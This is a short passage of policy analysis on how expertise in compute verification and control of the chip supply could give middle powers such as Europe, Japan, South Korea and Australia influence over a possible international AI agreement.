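Expertise in verification is most likely to give a country influence once the main powers want an agreement. They would then have to settle details such as where to put a meter and what counts as a false alarm, and a government with tested answers could change the text of the agreement. Expertise is much less likely to persuade the main powers to start negotiating or to give other countries a vote. Countries that supply chips have a better chance of getting a vote, because a register of chips and a ban on exports to violators would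 not work without them.

Suppliers can be vulnerable too, because American export rules apply to some chipmaking equipment made abroad with US technology. Brookings advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to use their hold over the chip supply as a threat, since this could provoke a confrontation. Australia has no comparable hold, but it could test the meters that chip exporters might require their customers to install.
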